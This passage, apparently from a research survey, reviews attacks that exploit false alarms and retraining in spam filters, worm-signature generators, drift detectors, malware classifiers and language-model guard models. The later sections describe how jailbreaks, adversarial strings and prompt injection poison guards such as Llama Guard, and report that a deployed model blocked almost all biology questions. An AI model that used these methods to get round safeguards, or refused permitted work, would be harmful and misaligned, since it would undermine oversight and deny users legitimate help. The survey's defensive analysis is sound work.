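Suppose a filter like this has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and that one word appears in 100 of the spam messages and in no legitimate ones. The word's score is close to 1. An attacker now sends harmless messages that contain the word, the filter blocks them, and users rescue 100 of them from the spam folder. After retraining, the word is about equally common in both kinds of mail, and its score drops to about one half. To lower a word's score this far, the attacker needs roughly as many rescued messages as there were spam messages containing the word in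 the training data. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues likewise expected words strongly associated with spam, such as "Viagra", to be harder to rehabilitate.

In the best-known experiment on SpamBayes, from 2008, Nelson and colleagues instead assumed that the filter would learn all of the attacker's messages as spam. The 2010 paper summarizes their results. They noted that an attacker who could also create messages labeled as legitimate would get spam through more easily. A rescued false alarm is such a message, but they didn't test that case.

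The study used a public collection of 92,189 emails, about 57% of them spam, and trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. In its "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails filled with huge numbers of ordinary words. The filter trains on these emails, correctly labeled as spam, and learns to treat every word in them as a sign of spam. It then starts to block legitimate mail.

They tried three word lists, and the attacks needed relatively few emails. A hypothetical list of every possible word quickly made the filter block all legitimate mail. A list of the 90,000 most common words in online discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary, because it included slang and common misspellings. But even the dictionary made the filter misclassify 10% of legitimate messages, which Barreno and colleagues consider enough to make a filter unusable.

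A "focused attack" tries to block one particular message, such as a customer's order to a competitor. The attacker guesses some of the words in it and sends spam containing them. In tests on 200 messages, the filter was trained on 5,000 emails and the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word. The effect on the chosen message was comparable to that of the attack with 90,000 words. Guessing half the words was often enough because their scores rose a lot, while those of the other words fell only slightly.

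These attacks are good evidence for the first premise, because an attacker can use a few emails to make a filter raise false alarms on other people's mail. This looks much less like an attack than a wave of strange messages would. The attacks are poor evidence for the later premises. Barreno and colleagues plausibly suggest that a user who loses enough legitimate mail will probably disable the filter and then see the spammer's advertisements, but the experiments involved no users.

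If users rescue their mail instead, retraining on it should work against the spammer. The rescued messages are ordinary correspondence, so they mostly lower the scores of ordinary words. The words that identify the spam rarely occur in these messages and keep their high scores. To benefit from the recalibration, the spammer needs users to switch the filter off, raise its threshold, or rescue messages that contain those identifying words.

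### Noise injection

Some systems learn what attacks look like from suspicious traffic. In the mid-2000s, researchers built several such systems to stop worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. A fast worm can infect many machines before an analyst writes a rule against it, so these systems collect suspicious traffic and search it for a common pattern, called a signature, which they use to block the worm.

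Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed how a worm can disrupt this process with decoy traffic. Their main target was Polygraph, a system for detecting worms that change their appearance with every copy. Such a worm usually has to keep a few bytes the same because the software flaw it uses depends on them, and Polygraph tries to find these bytes.

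In the attack, the worm sends a decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some long random strings with that one copy but lacks the bytes that exploit the flaw, so it can't infect anything. The system collects the worm and the decoy together because they arrive from the same source at about the same time. This works with several ways of collecting traffic. For example, if the system watches for machines that scan the network, it will treat everything such a machine sends afterwards as suspicious.

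Polygraph was built to tolerate some harmless traffic among the suspicious samples. It compares the samples in pairs, finds the strings each pair shares, and merges the pair whose shared strings would cause the fewest false alarms on normal traffic. Two copies of the worm share the few bytes that exploit the flaw, while a copy and its own decoy share the long random strings. In a simplified model where each byte occurs in normal traffic with probability *p*, a set of strings totaling *m* bytes occurs there with probability *p*^*m*, so longer strings cause fewer false alarms. Polygraph therefore merges each copy with its decoy and produces signatures from random strings that no other copy of the worm contains.

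Polygraph's developers had reported that it could cope with at least 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% noise, or one decoy per copy of the worm, was enough to prevent it from reliably producing useful signatures when an attacker designed the noise to do so. Tests with ordinary noise had therefore made Polygraph look much more robust against an attacker than it was. Testing only on accidental false alarms could overstate any detector's robustness in the same way.

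This experiment covers more of a recalibration attack than the one on SpamBayes. The attacker sends harmless traffic, the system wrongly treats it as malicious, and later attacks get through because of what the system has learned. But the system had no signature for the worm beforehand, so the attack prevents a new defense rather than weakening an existing one. It also involves no human decision. An analyst who recognized the decoys as harmless and removed them would have restored the signature, whereas in the center-and-radius model the same correct judgment lets the attacker in. Reviewing false alarms can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the system then does with them.

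An attacker can produce a similar result without decoys. In the "red herring" attack, which Barreno and colleagues attribute to Newsome and colleagues, the attacker adds the same irrelevant feature to every early attack. The system learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the attack, so later attacks that leave it out get through.

### Allergy attacks

Signature generators can also learn to block harmless traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attacker who manipulates the generator into producing signatures that match normal traffic. The defender's own equipment then cuts off the network's users. Chung and Mok named the attack after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances.

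Barreno and colleagues describe how this works against a system called Autograph, which looks for infected machines and then writes blocking rules from the traffic they send. The attacker scans the network from one machine so that Autograph classes it as infected. The same machine then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a particular resource, such as a web page. Autograph finds a pattern in these packets and writes a rule that blocks everyone who requests that resource.

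Chung and Mok (2007) argue in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* that it isn't enough to check every new signature against a collection of normal traffic and reject any that match too much of it. They designed two attacks that get past such a check and tested them on Polygraph and a similar system, Hamsa. Using their experiments and a measure of damage based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by importance, they estimated that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

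An attacker's examples can lead the system to produce signatures that match characteristics common in normal traffic. Checking signatures against a collection of past normal traffic could, in principle, miss some that would block legitimate requests. The collection can't contain requests for tomorrow's news story, so an attacker who can predict part of a future request could get the system to block it in advance. The collection is also only a sample, and a signature that matches a rarely visited page might match nothing in it. Accepting only signatures that match nothing in the collection would not help with traffic missing from it.

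An allergy attack causes false alarms that the defender can't ignore, because each one blocks a real user. The defender will almost certainly recalibrate in some way, but that doesn't necessarily help the attacker. If the defender finds that a new signature is blocking a news site and deletes only that signature, the network is as well protected as it was before the attack. The attacker benefits only if the defender makes a broader change, such as switching off automatic signatures or exempting all traffic to a popular site. Repeated attacks would make switching off automatic signatures more tempting, since each bad signature locks out users until somebody finds it. If the defender did so, the network would have only handwritten rules to stop a later worm, and the system was built because those rules take too long to write.

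## Attacks on the drift detectors that decide when to retrain

The attacks in the previous section work only if the defender retrains. Some defenders retrain on a schedule, while others wait for a drift detector to signal that the data have changed. An attacker who can influence that signal might trigger retraining early, supply the examples used for it, or prevent it when the model is out of date.

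A drift detector gives a false drift signal when it reports a change that doesn't call for retraining. This differs from a false alarm about a single event.

### Two ways to notice a change

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes more than a dozen drift detectors. Most either track a model's errors or compare older data with newer data.

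The Drift Detection Method, one of the first and most popular drift detectors, assumes that a rising error rate means the data have changed. Suppose the detector it monitors is normally wrong on 5% of events and the defender checks 1,000 events at a time. The standard deviation of the measured error rate is then √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A test that signals drift at three standard deviations above normal would do so at an error rate of about 7.1%.

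A confirmed false alarm counts as an error, so an attacker could set off this signal by adding 23 of them to 1,000 other events. This assumes that somebody labels every event, which few security teams can do.

A test that compares two windows of data can work without labels. ADWIN, for example, compares a window of older values with a window of newer ones and signals drift when their means differ by more than a threshold. If the values are features of the events, such a test reacts to any large change, even one that doesn't make the detector less accurate. An attacker could therefore cause a false drift signal with unusual traffic that raises no alerts.

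Many drift detectors signal at two levels. The first is a warning, which makes the system start storing recent events and training a new model on them in the background. The second makes the system replace the old model with the new one. An attacker who triggers the warning and keeps sending the same traffic therefore supplies some of the new model's training data.

Other systems use a drift detector to rank individual events. A person labels the most unusual ones, which go into the next training set.

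### Fake drift and blocked adaptation

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways to poison a stream of data. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted examples, with wrong labels or altered features. They expect this to interfere with the response to real change, but not to cause false drift signals.

In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts examples that form a consistent pattern, as a genuine new kind of event would. Outlier filters miss these examples, which can cause false drift signals. The attacker needs to know a lot about the real data to build such a pattern.

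The harm depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker injects a fake pattern while the real data are stable, the system adapts to a change that never happened, which wastes computing time and makes the model less accurate. Poisoned examples sent during a real change can contradict it and slow or cancel the adaptation. If an expert can label only a few examples, fake ones may use up those labels because they look informative, and reviewing them takes the expert's time even if the expert recognizes them as fake.

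Forced adaptation resembles the second premise of a recalibration attack, because the defender changes the model in response to the attacker's events. Blocked adaptation could help with the fourth premise, because an attacker who has already found or created a gap in a detector would want to prevent the retraining that might close it. But Korycki and Krawczyk's attacker mainly wants to damage the system's accuracy, and they don't describe a particular attack that the damaged system later lets through.

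### A drift detector that discounts suspicious data

Their defense is a drift detector built on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and rebuild them. For each new event, it compares the original features and label with the rebuilt ones. The reconstruction error is

√(sum of the squared differences).

When the data change, the network rebuilds events less accurately. The drift detector averages the error over a batch of 25 to 100 events and fits a trend line to recent averages. It then tests whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend up to the next, and signals drift if it doesn't.

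If the network learned from poisoned examples, it would get better at reconstructing them and stop detecting them. Korycki and Krawczyk therefore added two protections. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on each training step. The other models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

They compared it with five existing drift detectors on 12 streams of one to ten million events. Six streams were artificial and six were real, including records of network intrusions and botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices. They simulated instance-based poisoning by changing the labels of 5% to 25% of events at random, and concept-based poisoning by inserting 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 events each.

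The table gives their robustness scores on the two security streams, where a higher score is better.

| Stream and attack | Five existing drift detectors | New drift detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intrusions, changed labels | 0.60–0.69 | 0.83 |
| Intrusions, inserted patterns | 0.35–0.47 | 0.76 |
| Botnets, changed labels | 0.73–0.87 | 0.95 |
| Botnets, inserted patterns | 0.63–0.74 | 0.90 |

The new drift detector scored best on all 12 streams under both attacks. The inserted patterns made up at most about 2.5% of any stream, yet they did more damage than the changed labels. When enough patterns were inserted, the models that relied on the existing drift detectors did worse than random guessing.

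The sizes of these scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the share of accuracy lost under attack, which would make a higher score worse, but they rank higher scores as better. Their printed formula for averaging over five attack strengths also can't give a result above 0.2. The scores may be the share of accuracy that remained, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

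The two protections account for much of the advantage. On the intrusion records with inserted patterns, the network scored 0.26 without either protection, 0.53 with the first, 0.62 with the second and 0.72 with both. These scores are averaged over tests with all of the labels and tests with only some of them.

These experiments are good evidence that poisoning can harm a system that relies on a drift detector, but they don't test false alarms. Changing labels requires control that a recalibration attacker doesn't need, because analysts label chaff correctly. A standard data generator produced the inserted patterns, whereas a real attacker might study the drift detector first. Korycki and Krawczyk measured the final model's accuracy, not the number of false drift signals, so the results don't show how often the attacks forced needless retraining.

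### Drift that two windows cannot reveal

An attacker may instead want the drift detector not to raise an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) explains how to construct data that keep changing without triggering a test that compares two windows.

Suppose a drift detector compares the latest 100 events with the 100 before them, and the events alternate between two very different sources, 50 at a time. Any 100 consecutive events contain exactly 50 from each source. Both windows therefore always hold the same mixture, and comparing their contents doesn't reveal the changes.

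To state this in general, let *P* and *Q* be the two sources and let *f*(*t*) be the probability that an event at time *t* comes from *P*. The distribution of events at that time is

*f*(*t*)·*P* + (1 − *f*(*t*))·*Q*.

A window of length *l* contains the average of this mixture over *l*. Hinder and colleagues prove which functions *f* keep the two averages equal at all times:

- If both windows slide along with the data, *f* has to repeat every *l*.
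- If the older window stays fixed at the start of the stream, *f* has to repeat every *l* after that window, with the same average as inside it.
- If the older window keeps growing, *f* can vary inside the initial window but has to stay constant afterwards, at that window's average.

A more sensitive statistical test doesn't help, because the windows don't differ. A growing window helps a lot, since it leaves the attacker almost no freedom after the start.

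Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 events. They ran each test 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream; a value near zero means the test detected the drift. With two sliding windows of 100 events, most p-values for a repeating stream lay between 0.27 and 0.39, so the test missed the drift. With a fixed older window of 100 events, most lay between 0.28 and 0.63. When they lengthened that window to 150 events, the p-values dropped to 0.00, because the window no longer held a whole number of repetitions.

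A defender can run several drift detectors with different window lengths, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. The lengths need to be chosen carefully, because sliding windows of 100 and 150 events would both miss a stream that switches sources every 25 events.

The attack is harder to carry out on a live network than these results suggest. Hinder and colleagues controlled the whole stream, and the theorem requires the pattern to be present from the start. If an attacker starts to alternate on a network that was previously stable, one window will contain more of the new traffic than the other for a while, and the drift detector can detect the difference. They also warn that such streams may be numerically unstable, so small deviations from the pattern could make the streams detectable.

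They used the same blind spot to monitor a water supply for leaks. Demand for water follows a weekly cycle, and a drift detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends. With one-week windows, it mainly reacted to the leak. A company could also use one-week windows to remove false drift signals from its network traffic, but after the first couple of weeks the drift detector would miss malicious traffic that repeats every week. Recalibrating the drift detector would create this gap, although Hinder and colleagues did not test an attacker who provokes such a change.

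### Malware that has to get past two models

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) of the University of Toronto attacked a malware classifier together with the drift detector that selects its new training data. Their study comes much closer to a recalibration attack through retraining.

The defender in the study trains a neural network to separate malware from harmless programs. A drift detector then ranks the programs from a later month by how unusual they are. A person examines the top 500, and the defender blocks any malware among them. A malicious program therefore gets through only if the network classifies it as harmless and the drift detector ranks it below the top 500.

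They used two collections of programs:

| | Windows programs (Bodmas) | Android apps (Androzoo) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware in the training set | 4,741 | 4,542 |
| Harmless programs in the training set | 17,565 | 40,947 |
| Malware in the later month | 2,494 | 406 |
| Harmless programs in the later month | 3,718 | 3,697 |

Examining 500 programs covers about 8% of the later month's Windows programs and 12% of its Android apps. Few teams could examine such a large share of their network alerts.

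The study tested two drift detectors. The first, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each program's features into a short list of numbers and rebuild them from it. Training also pulls programs of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. CADE treats a program as drifted if its distance from the center of each class is unusual for that class. It resembles the center-and-radius detector described earlier, except that the network learns where to place each program.

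Transcendent compares a program with the training examples of its assigned class. It calculates the share of those examples that fit the class no better than the program does, then multiplies that share by a measure of how poorly the program fits the other class. A low result means that the program has drifted.

The attacker knows 10% of the training programs and uses them to build substitute models. The attacker then uses these models to look for one set of changes that makes malware in general look harmless without breaking it. The changes can add material to a program but not remove any, which leaves only 17 of the 2,381 features in the Windows collection open to change.

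To poison the models, the attacker makes the same changes to harmless programs and uploads them to a public collection from which the defender takes new examples. The defender adds the most drifted of these to the training set, with the correct label "harmless", and retrains both models. The attacker wants the models to associate the changes with harmless programs, so that malware with the same changes gets through.

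Against the classifier alone, the attack got 87% to 100% of the altered malware accepted with 100 poisoned Windows programs, depending on the substitute model, and 91% to 100% with 1,000.

Adding more poisoned programs sometimes lowered the attacker's success against the classifier and a drift detector together. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder's limited space. The autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs distinct enough to rebuild each one, and they can't all fit near the center of the harmless class. It therefore learns to place programs with the attacker's changes farther out. Malware with the same changes lands there too, and the drift detector flags it as unusual.

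Their measurements partly support this explanation. In one Windows test with an autoencoder that compressed each program into eight numbers, the average distance of the altered malware from the harmless center rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. When the attacker used a different kind of substitute model, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. With a larger autoencoder, it also fell in the Windows tests but often rose in the Android tests. Adding more poison can therefore work against the attacker, but it doesn't do so reliably.

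In the center-and-radius model with a fixed radius, by contrast, each chaff event moves the center closer to the chaff. An attacker who relied on that model could send far too much chaff to a system like CADE.

Several assumptions in the study favor the attacker. In Yang, Lie and Papernot's retraining setup, every new example comes from the attacker, whereas a real defender would also add genuine programs. They also assume that the person labeling the examples never notices the odd material in them. They justify this by the volume of new programs, which is plausible for a public collection but less so for 500 programs already singled out as unusual.

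This experiment reproduces much of the attack. The defender notices harmless programs, labels them correctly and trains the models on them, and later malware exploits what the models have learned. However, the defender notices the programs because they look unusual, whether or not the classifier has flagged them as malicious. The defender also retrains routinely, so the study doesn't show that false alarms would cause retraining.

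### When retraining helps the defender

Retraining can also undermine an attacker's preparations. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports that continuous retraining can make evasion less effective against network intrusion detectors, even without training on examples of the attack. In the tests, the defender retrained periodically on recent data and did not use a drift detector.

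A likely reason is that an evasion attacker prepares traffic for one version of the model, and the next version has a different decision boundary. elShehaby and Matrawy add that outsiders normally can't see an intrusion detector's output, so they would struggle to track the changes. A recalibration attacker has the same difficulty.

But a recalibration attacker wants the model to change and supplies some of the retraining data, so evidence that retraining disrupts evasion doesn't show that it would disrupt this attacker. The same evidence implies that a defender who stopped retraining to avoid poisoning would probably become easier to evade.

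Tests of drift-triggered retraining support the same conclusion. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) proposes a framework called Predict-Detect, which hides some of its information from the attacker. It splits the data's features between two models, giving each a fair share of the informative ones. The prediction model classifies each event as malicious or benign. The detection model classifies the event separately, using the other features, and the framework never reveals that result.

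An attacker who probes the system learns to fool only the prediction model. When the real attack comes, the hidden model still recognizes many of the malicious events, so the two models disagree more often. The framework signals possible drift when the rate of disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from normal. A person then labels a batch of new events, and the framework retrains only if the prediction model's accuracy on them has dropped significantly.

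Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets, including one of ordinary and phishing web pages. They simulated an attacker who probed the system, attacked it, and started again after each retraining. The table shows the results for five such attacks on the phishing detector in a stream of 100,000 events.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of events labeled |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retraining | 51% | 0% |
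| Retraining when the error rate rises | 96% | 100% |
| Watching for events the model is unsure about | 62% | 2% |
| Predict-Detect, same division of features | 93% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, new division after each attack | 95% | 5% |

Retraining was clearly worthwhile here, and Predict-Detect nearly matched the accuracy of full labeling with about a twentieth of the labels. The method that monitored for uncertain events missed three of the five attacks because the simulated attacker discarded any attack that a model might classify with low confidence. The streams were simulated and half of their events were malicious, so the results are weak evidence about networks where attacks are very rare.

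The framework also raised some false drift signals. On a set of handwritten digits, it signaled drift seven times for five attacks. Each signal required 1,000 labels, so the two extra signals required labels for 2% of the stream. An attacker who could cause many false drift signals would waste a lot of the defender's time, even if the label check prevented every needless retraining.

### Attackers who switch back and forth

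An attacker could also exploit retraining by alternating between kinds of attack. After a confirmed attack, Predict-Detect retrains only on the newly labeled events. If these contain only one kind of attack, the new model may no longer recognize an earlier kind. The attacker could then return to the earlier kind, wait for the system to adapt, and switch again. The five simulated attacks don't test this, because the attacker built a new attack each time by probing the latest model.

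Hinder and colleagues' construction also suggests that a drift detector that compares two windows may not detect individual switches if the attacker makes them at the right interval. It would probably still detect the start of the alternation, so the defender would have one chance to react.

A defender can limit the damage by keeping older examples or models. Korycki and Krawczyk mention that some systems store models trained on earlier patterns and reuse them when those patterns return. This takes more memory and computing time, but it removes much of what an attacker gains by switching back to an earlier pattern.

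Sethi and Kantardzic point out a different risk from repeated attacks. If the framework divides the features anew after each attack, some hidden features move into the prediction model, where an attacker can probe them. Over several rounds, a patient attacker could learn about most of the features. They found no record of anyone doing this, but they recommend keeping the same division whenever possible. In the tests with five attacks, keeping the same division lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

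### Why a label check doesn't stop chaff

In Sethi and Kantardzic's check on labeled events, a person confirms that something is wrong before the system retrains. This prevents retraining when the data have changed but the detector still works well. Chaff would still pass the check, because a false alarm is a real error by the detector.

The framework assumes that an attack changes only malicious events, but a recalibration attack changes the harmless ones. Suppose an attacker sends chaff, harmless events that the prediction model misclassifies as malicious. The hidden model uses other features and may correctly classify the chaff as harmless, so the two models disagree more often. This triggers a request for labels, and an expert correctly marks the chaff as harmless. The prediction model's measured accuracy falls, which confirms the drift, and the framework retrains both models on the chaff.

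One version of the framework, meant for streams in which attacks are rare, would make this easier. It reserves up to half of the labels for events on which the two models disagree. In a test on artificial data, one event in ten was malicious and the defender could label 10% of the events collected after a signal. This version raised the malicious share of the labeled events from 10% to 43%. But chaff also causes disagreement, so it could take up labels that would otherwise go to real attacks.

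None of the experiments described here started with false alarms, so this sequence remains a prediction from the framework's design. If it worked, both retrained models would classify events like the chaff as harmless. A later attack that resembled the chaff closely enough to fool both models would raise no alert. It would also cause no drift signal, because the models would agree about it.

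## False alarms in text filters and guard models

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks content it labels as harmful. When it raises a false alarm, a user who asked something harmless gets a refusal.

Users see wrong refusals and can complain about them, but a harmful answer that the guard model misses usually reaches someone who wanted it and won't report it. The developer therefore hears mostly about wrong refusals, and the quickest way to stop the complaints is to make the guard model less strict.

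### Setting the threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tunes a guard model to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most tests, Anthropic set the threshold so that the guard refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's questions to ChatGPT. An outsider can't move this threshold by sending inputs meant to cause false alarms, because the collection doesn't change, though Anthropic could choose a different percentage.

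Anthropic had outsiders search for jailbreaks that the guard misses. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to give answers its developer wants it to withhold. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| Guard | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
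|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier design, separate checks on question and answer | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One check on question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| The same in two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

All three later designs refused less than the earlier one, and testers found fewer jailbreaks per attempt. A developer under pressure to reduce refusals can therefore sometimes do so without missing more attacks. The counts are too small to rank the later designs against each other.

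In the final version, a first check that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage takes some computing time, but the user never notices it.

The first version of this guard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in 5,000. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this increase and the extra computation limited the guard's practical use. So a developer may regard even four extra refusals in a thousand as a problem.

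All these rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic that triggers a false alarm. They don't measure the share of refusals that are wrong. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real request for help with a weapon, and the guard refuses every such request. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, only 2% of refusals would be correct, the same share as in Axelsson's example.

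Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

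The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure also includes correct refusals, and The Register asked for more precise numbers but got no answer. 5% is a hundred times the 0.05% above, but a session can contain many exchanges and these safeguards cover more subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards.

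### RedHerring

Websites use similar classifiers to filter what people post. Some could add an attack detector, which checks whether somebody has reworded a text to fool the filter, and have a human moderator review whatever it flags. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) designed an attack on this detector. The attack adds words to a text until the detector raises an alarm, using only words that leave the filter's answer correct and the meaning much the same to a reader. The moderator then gets a warning about a text that the filter classified correctly.

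Someone did tamper with the text, so the alarm is false only in that the tampering does no harm, as with the pointless port scan.

Rusert tested the attack on news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and on three collections of film reviews sorted into positive and negative (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2). There were three attack detectors:

- WDR removes one word at a time and examines how the filter's output changes.
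- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the filter becomes less sure of its answer.
- UAPAD adds a small standard disturbance to the text's numerical form and raises an alarm if the filter's answer changes.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack detector lost on average.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | 26 | 48 | 45 |
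| IMDB | 20 | 71 | 20 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| SST-2 | 54 | 60 | 41 |

The filters' accuracy rose by three to eight points on average, because the attack rejects any word that would make the filter fail. In one test on news articles, FGWS flagged 18% of texts before the attack and 69% after it. Some of the attack detectors performed poorly even before the attack. With one of the filters, WDR flagged 45% of untouched Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and 94% after the attack.

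The attacker needs to send many queries to both the filter and the attack detector and read their confidence scores, which a website has little reason to reveal.

Rusert reasons that the attack will make moderators stop trusting the attack detector and that the company may abandon it, which would be an extreme form of recalibration. The experiment did not measure this. Three people saw 120 texts with the labels from the filter and the attack detector, and judged whether an attack was under way. They agreed with the attack detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by a conventional attack and 87% of untouched texts.

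This shows that people often disbelieve such an alarm when they see it. It doesn't show that they trust the next alarm less, or that anyone would switch the attack detector off. The same evidence is missing for the people who approve AI agents' actions, whom MITRE's entry on chaff describes as a target.

The proposed defense is to ignore the alarm when the filter is very confident, since conventional attacks usually lower that confidence. With a confidence cut-off of about 90% on news articles, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%. But its detection rate for the conventional attack fell from 96.8% to 88.9%, so it missed more than three times as many real attacks as before.

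This defense adds an exclusion in response to false alarms that an attacker caused, and the exclusion lets more attacks through. An attacker who knew about it would look for a rewording that makes the filter confidently wrong, which Rusert did not test. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts was not a good alternative, because it raised accuracy against a new round of the attack on Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 3% to 11% before retraining to only 12% to 16% after.

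### Making a guard refuse harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short texts that make a guard refuse any harmless request containing them. They wanted to show that an attacker could lock a particular user out of a service, for instance by tampering with a template that the user's software adds to every request.

The main target was Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta. An attacker with a copy of the model could get it to flag 98.8% of harmless requests by appending about 40 characters. With only English words, the attacker could reach 97.4% using 30 characters. An attacker who could only send queries and read the answers still reached about 85%.

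The attack was much less effective against OpenAI's GPT-4o, causing at most 15.5% of requests to fail. Text prepared on Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to refuse in only 0.7% of cases. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial guards. Within Meta's series, however, later versions were more vulnerable. With the text inserted at a random position, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time on the first Llama Guard, 79.6% on the second and 83.5% on the third.

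Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defenses against manipulated prompts. Both made the attack less effective, but they reduced the guard's detection rate to below 30% and raised its ordinary false alarm rate above 10%. A developer who adopted either one to stop the refusals would have a guard that missed most of what it was meant to detect.

But a developer has an easier option than recalibrating the guard. If a user complains that everything gets refused, the developer can look at the requests, find the odd string they share and remove it. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of manual check when many requests fail. These attacks are therefore good evidence that an attacker can cause repeated false alarms, but no evidence that developers would recalibrate the guard in response.

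### Rapid response

New jailbreaks appear all the time, and a developer may have only a few examples of each. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to retrain a guard on very little:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that got past the guard, for example by examining the model's answers afterwards.
2. A second language model writes many variants of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The paper calls this step "proliferation".
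3. The developer retrains the guard on the variants, labeled harmful, together with an equal number of harmless questions from WildChat.
4. The developer resets the threshold so that the refusal rate stays where it was before.

The test covered six kinds of jailbreak. Retraining after a single example of each reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the second model's variants. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the second model made 1,000 attempts at variants for each kind.

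The method is designed to train on examples from outsiders who attack the system. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know how a developer responds might learn to exploit that response.

### Rapid Poison

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rapid Poison*. They say that Anthropic uses rapid response in its production safeguards, but they ran their experiments on Llama Guard 4 and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants.

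Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks, which must still work or the developer won't collect them. The attacker can't alter the harmless examples, change labels or see inside the guard. The training set holds 6,000 examples, half of them variants of 900 collected jailbreaks. Each jailbreak produces slightly more than three variants, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks can supply at most 60 poisoned examples, or 1% of the set. The actual number is lower because the manipulation doesn't always succeed.

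The attack uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. These instructions lead the second model to write harmless text of the attacker's choice instead of variants. The developer's system labels this text as harmful, so the guard learns to treat whatever the examples have in common as a sign of a jailbreak. The allergy attacks of 2006 manipulated worm signatures in much the same way.

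With 1% poisoning, the retrained guard raised false alarms on most of the harmless content that the attacker had chosen:

| Chosen content | False alarms on it |
|---|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions in JSON, a common data format | 100% |
| Questions in plain text | 90.5% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| High school biology | 47% |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 98% |

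Without poisoning, the guard flagged almost none of the questions in the format and subject tests. The attack was fairly precise, with false alarms averaging 77.8% across five chosen subjects and 4.7% on other subjects. The guard that flagged 98% of questions about ChatGPT flagged 19% of those about Claude.

The results for ordinary questions on all subjects are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but the caption to the detailed results gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Either rate would make a guard unusable. The unpoisoned guard flagged only 0.8% to 3.2% of the same questions.

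The attack depends heavily on the hidden instructions. Without them, poisoned submissions caused false alarms on only 6% to 9.5% of questions that mentioned a chosen product. When Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini with a model that Meta had trained to ignore such instructions, the false alarm rate on professional law questions fell from 98% to zero. They expect a more determined attacker could get past that model's protection, because others have already done so.

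A language model that inspected each submission first missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, which is much more conspicuous than sending only 18.

The same paper reports that poisoning can also directly make the guard model miss harmful requests, which gives an attacker less reason to rely on false alarms.

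### A threshold that resets itself

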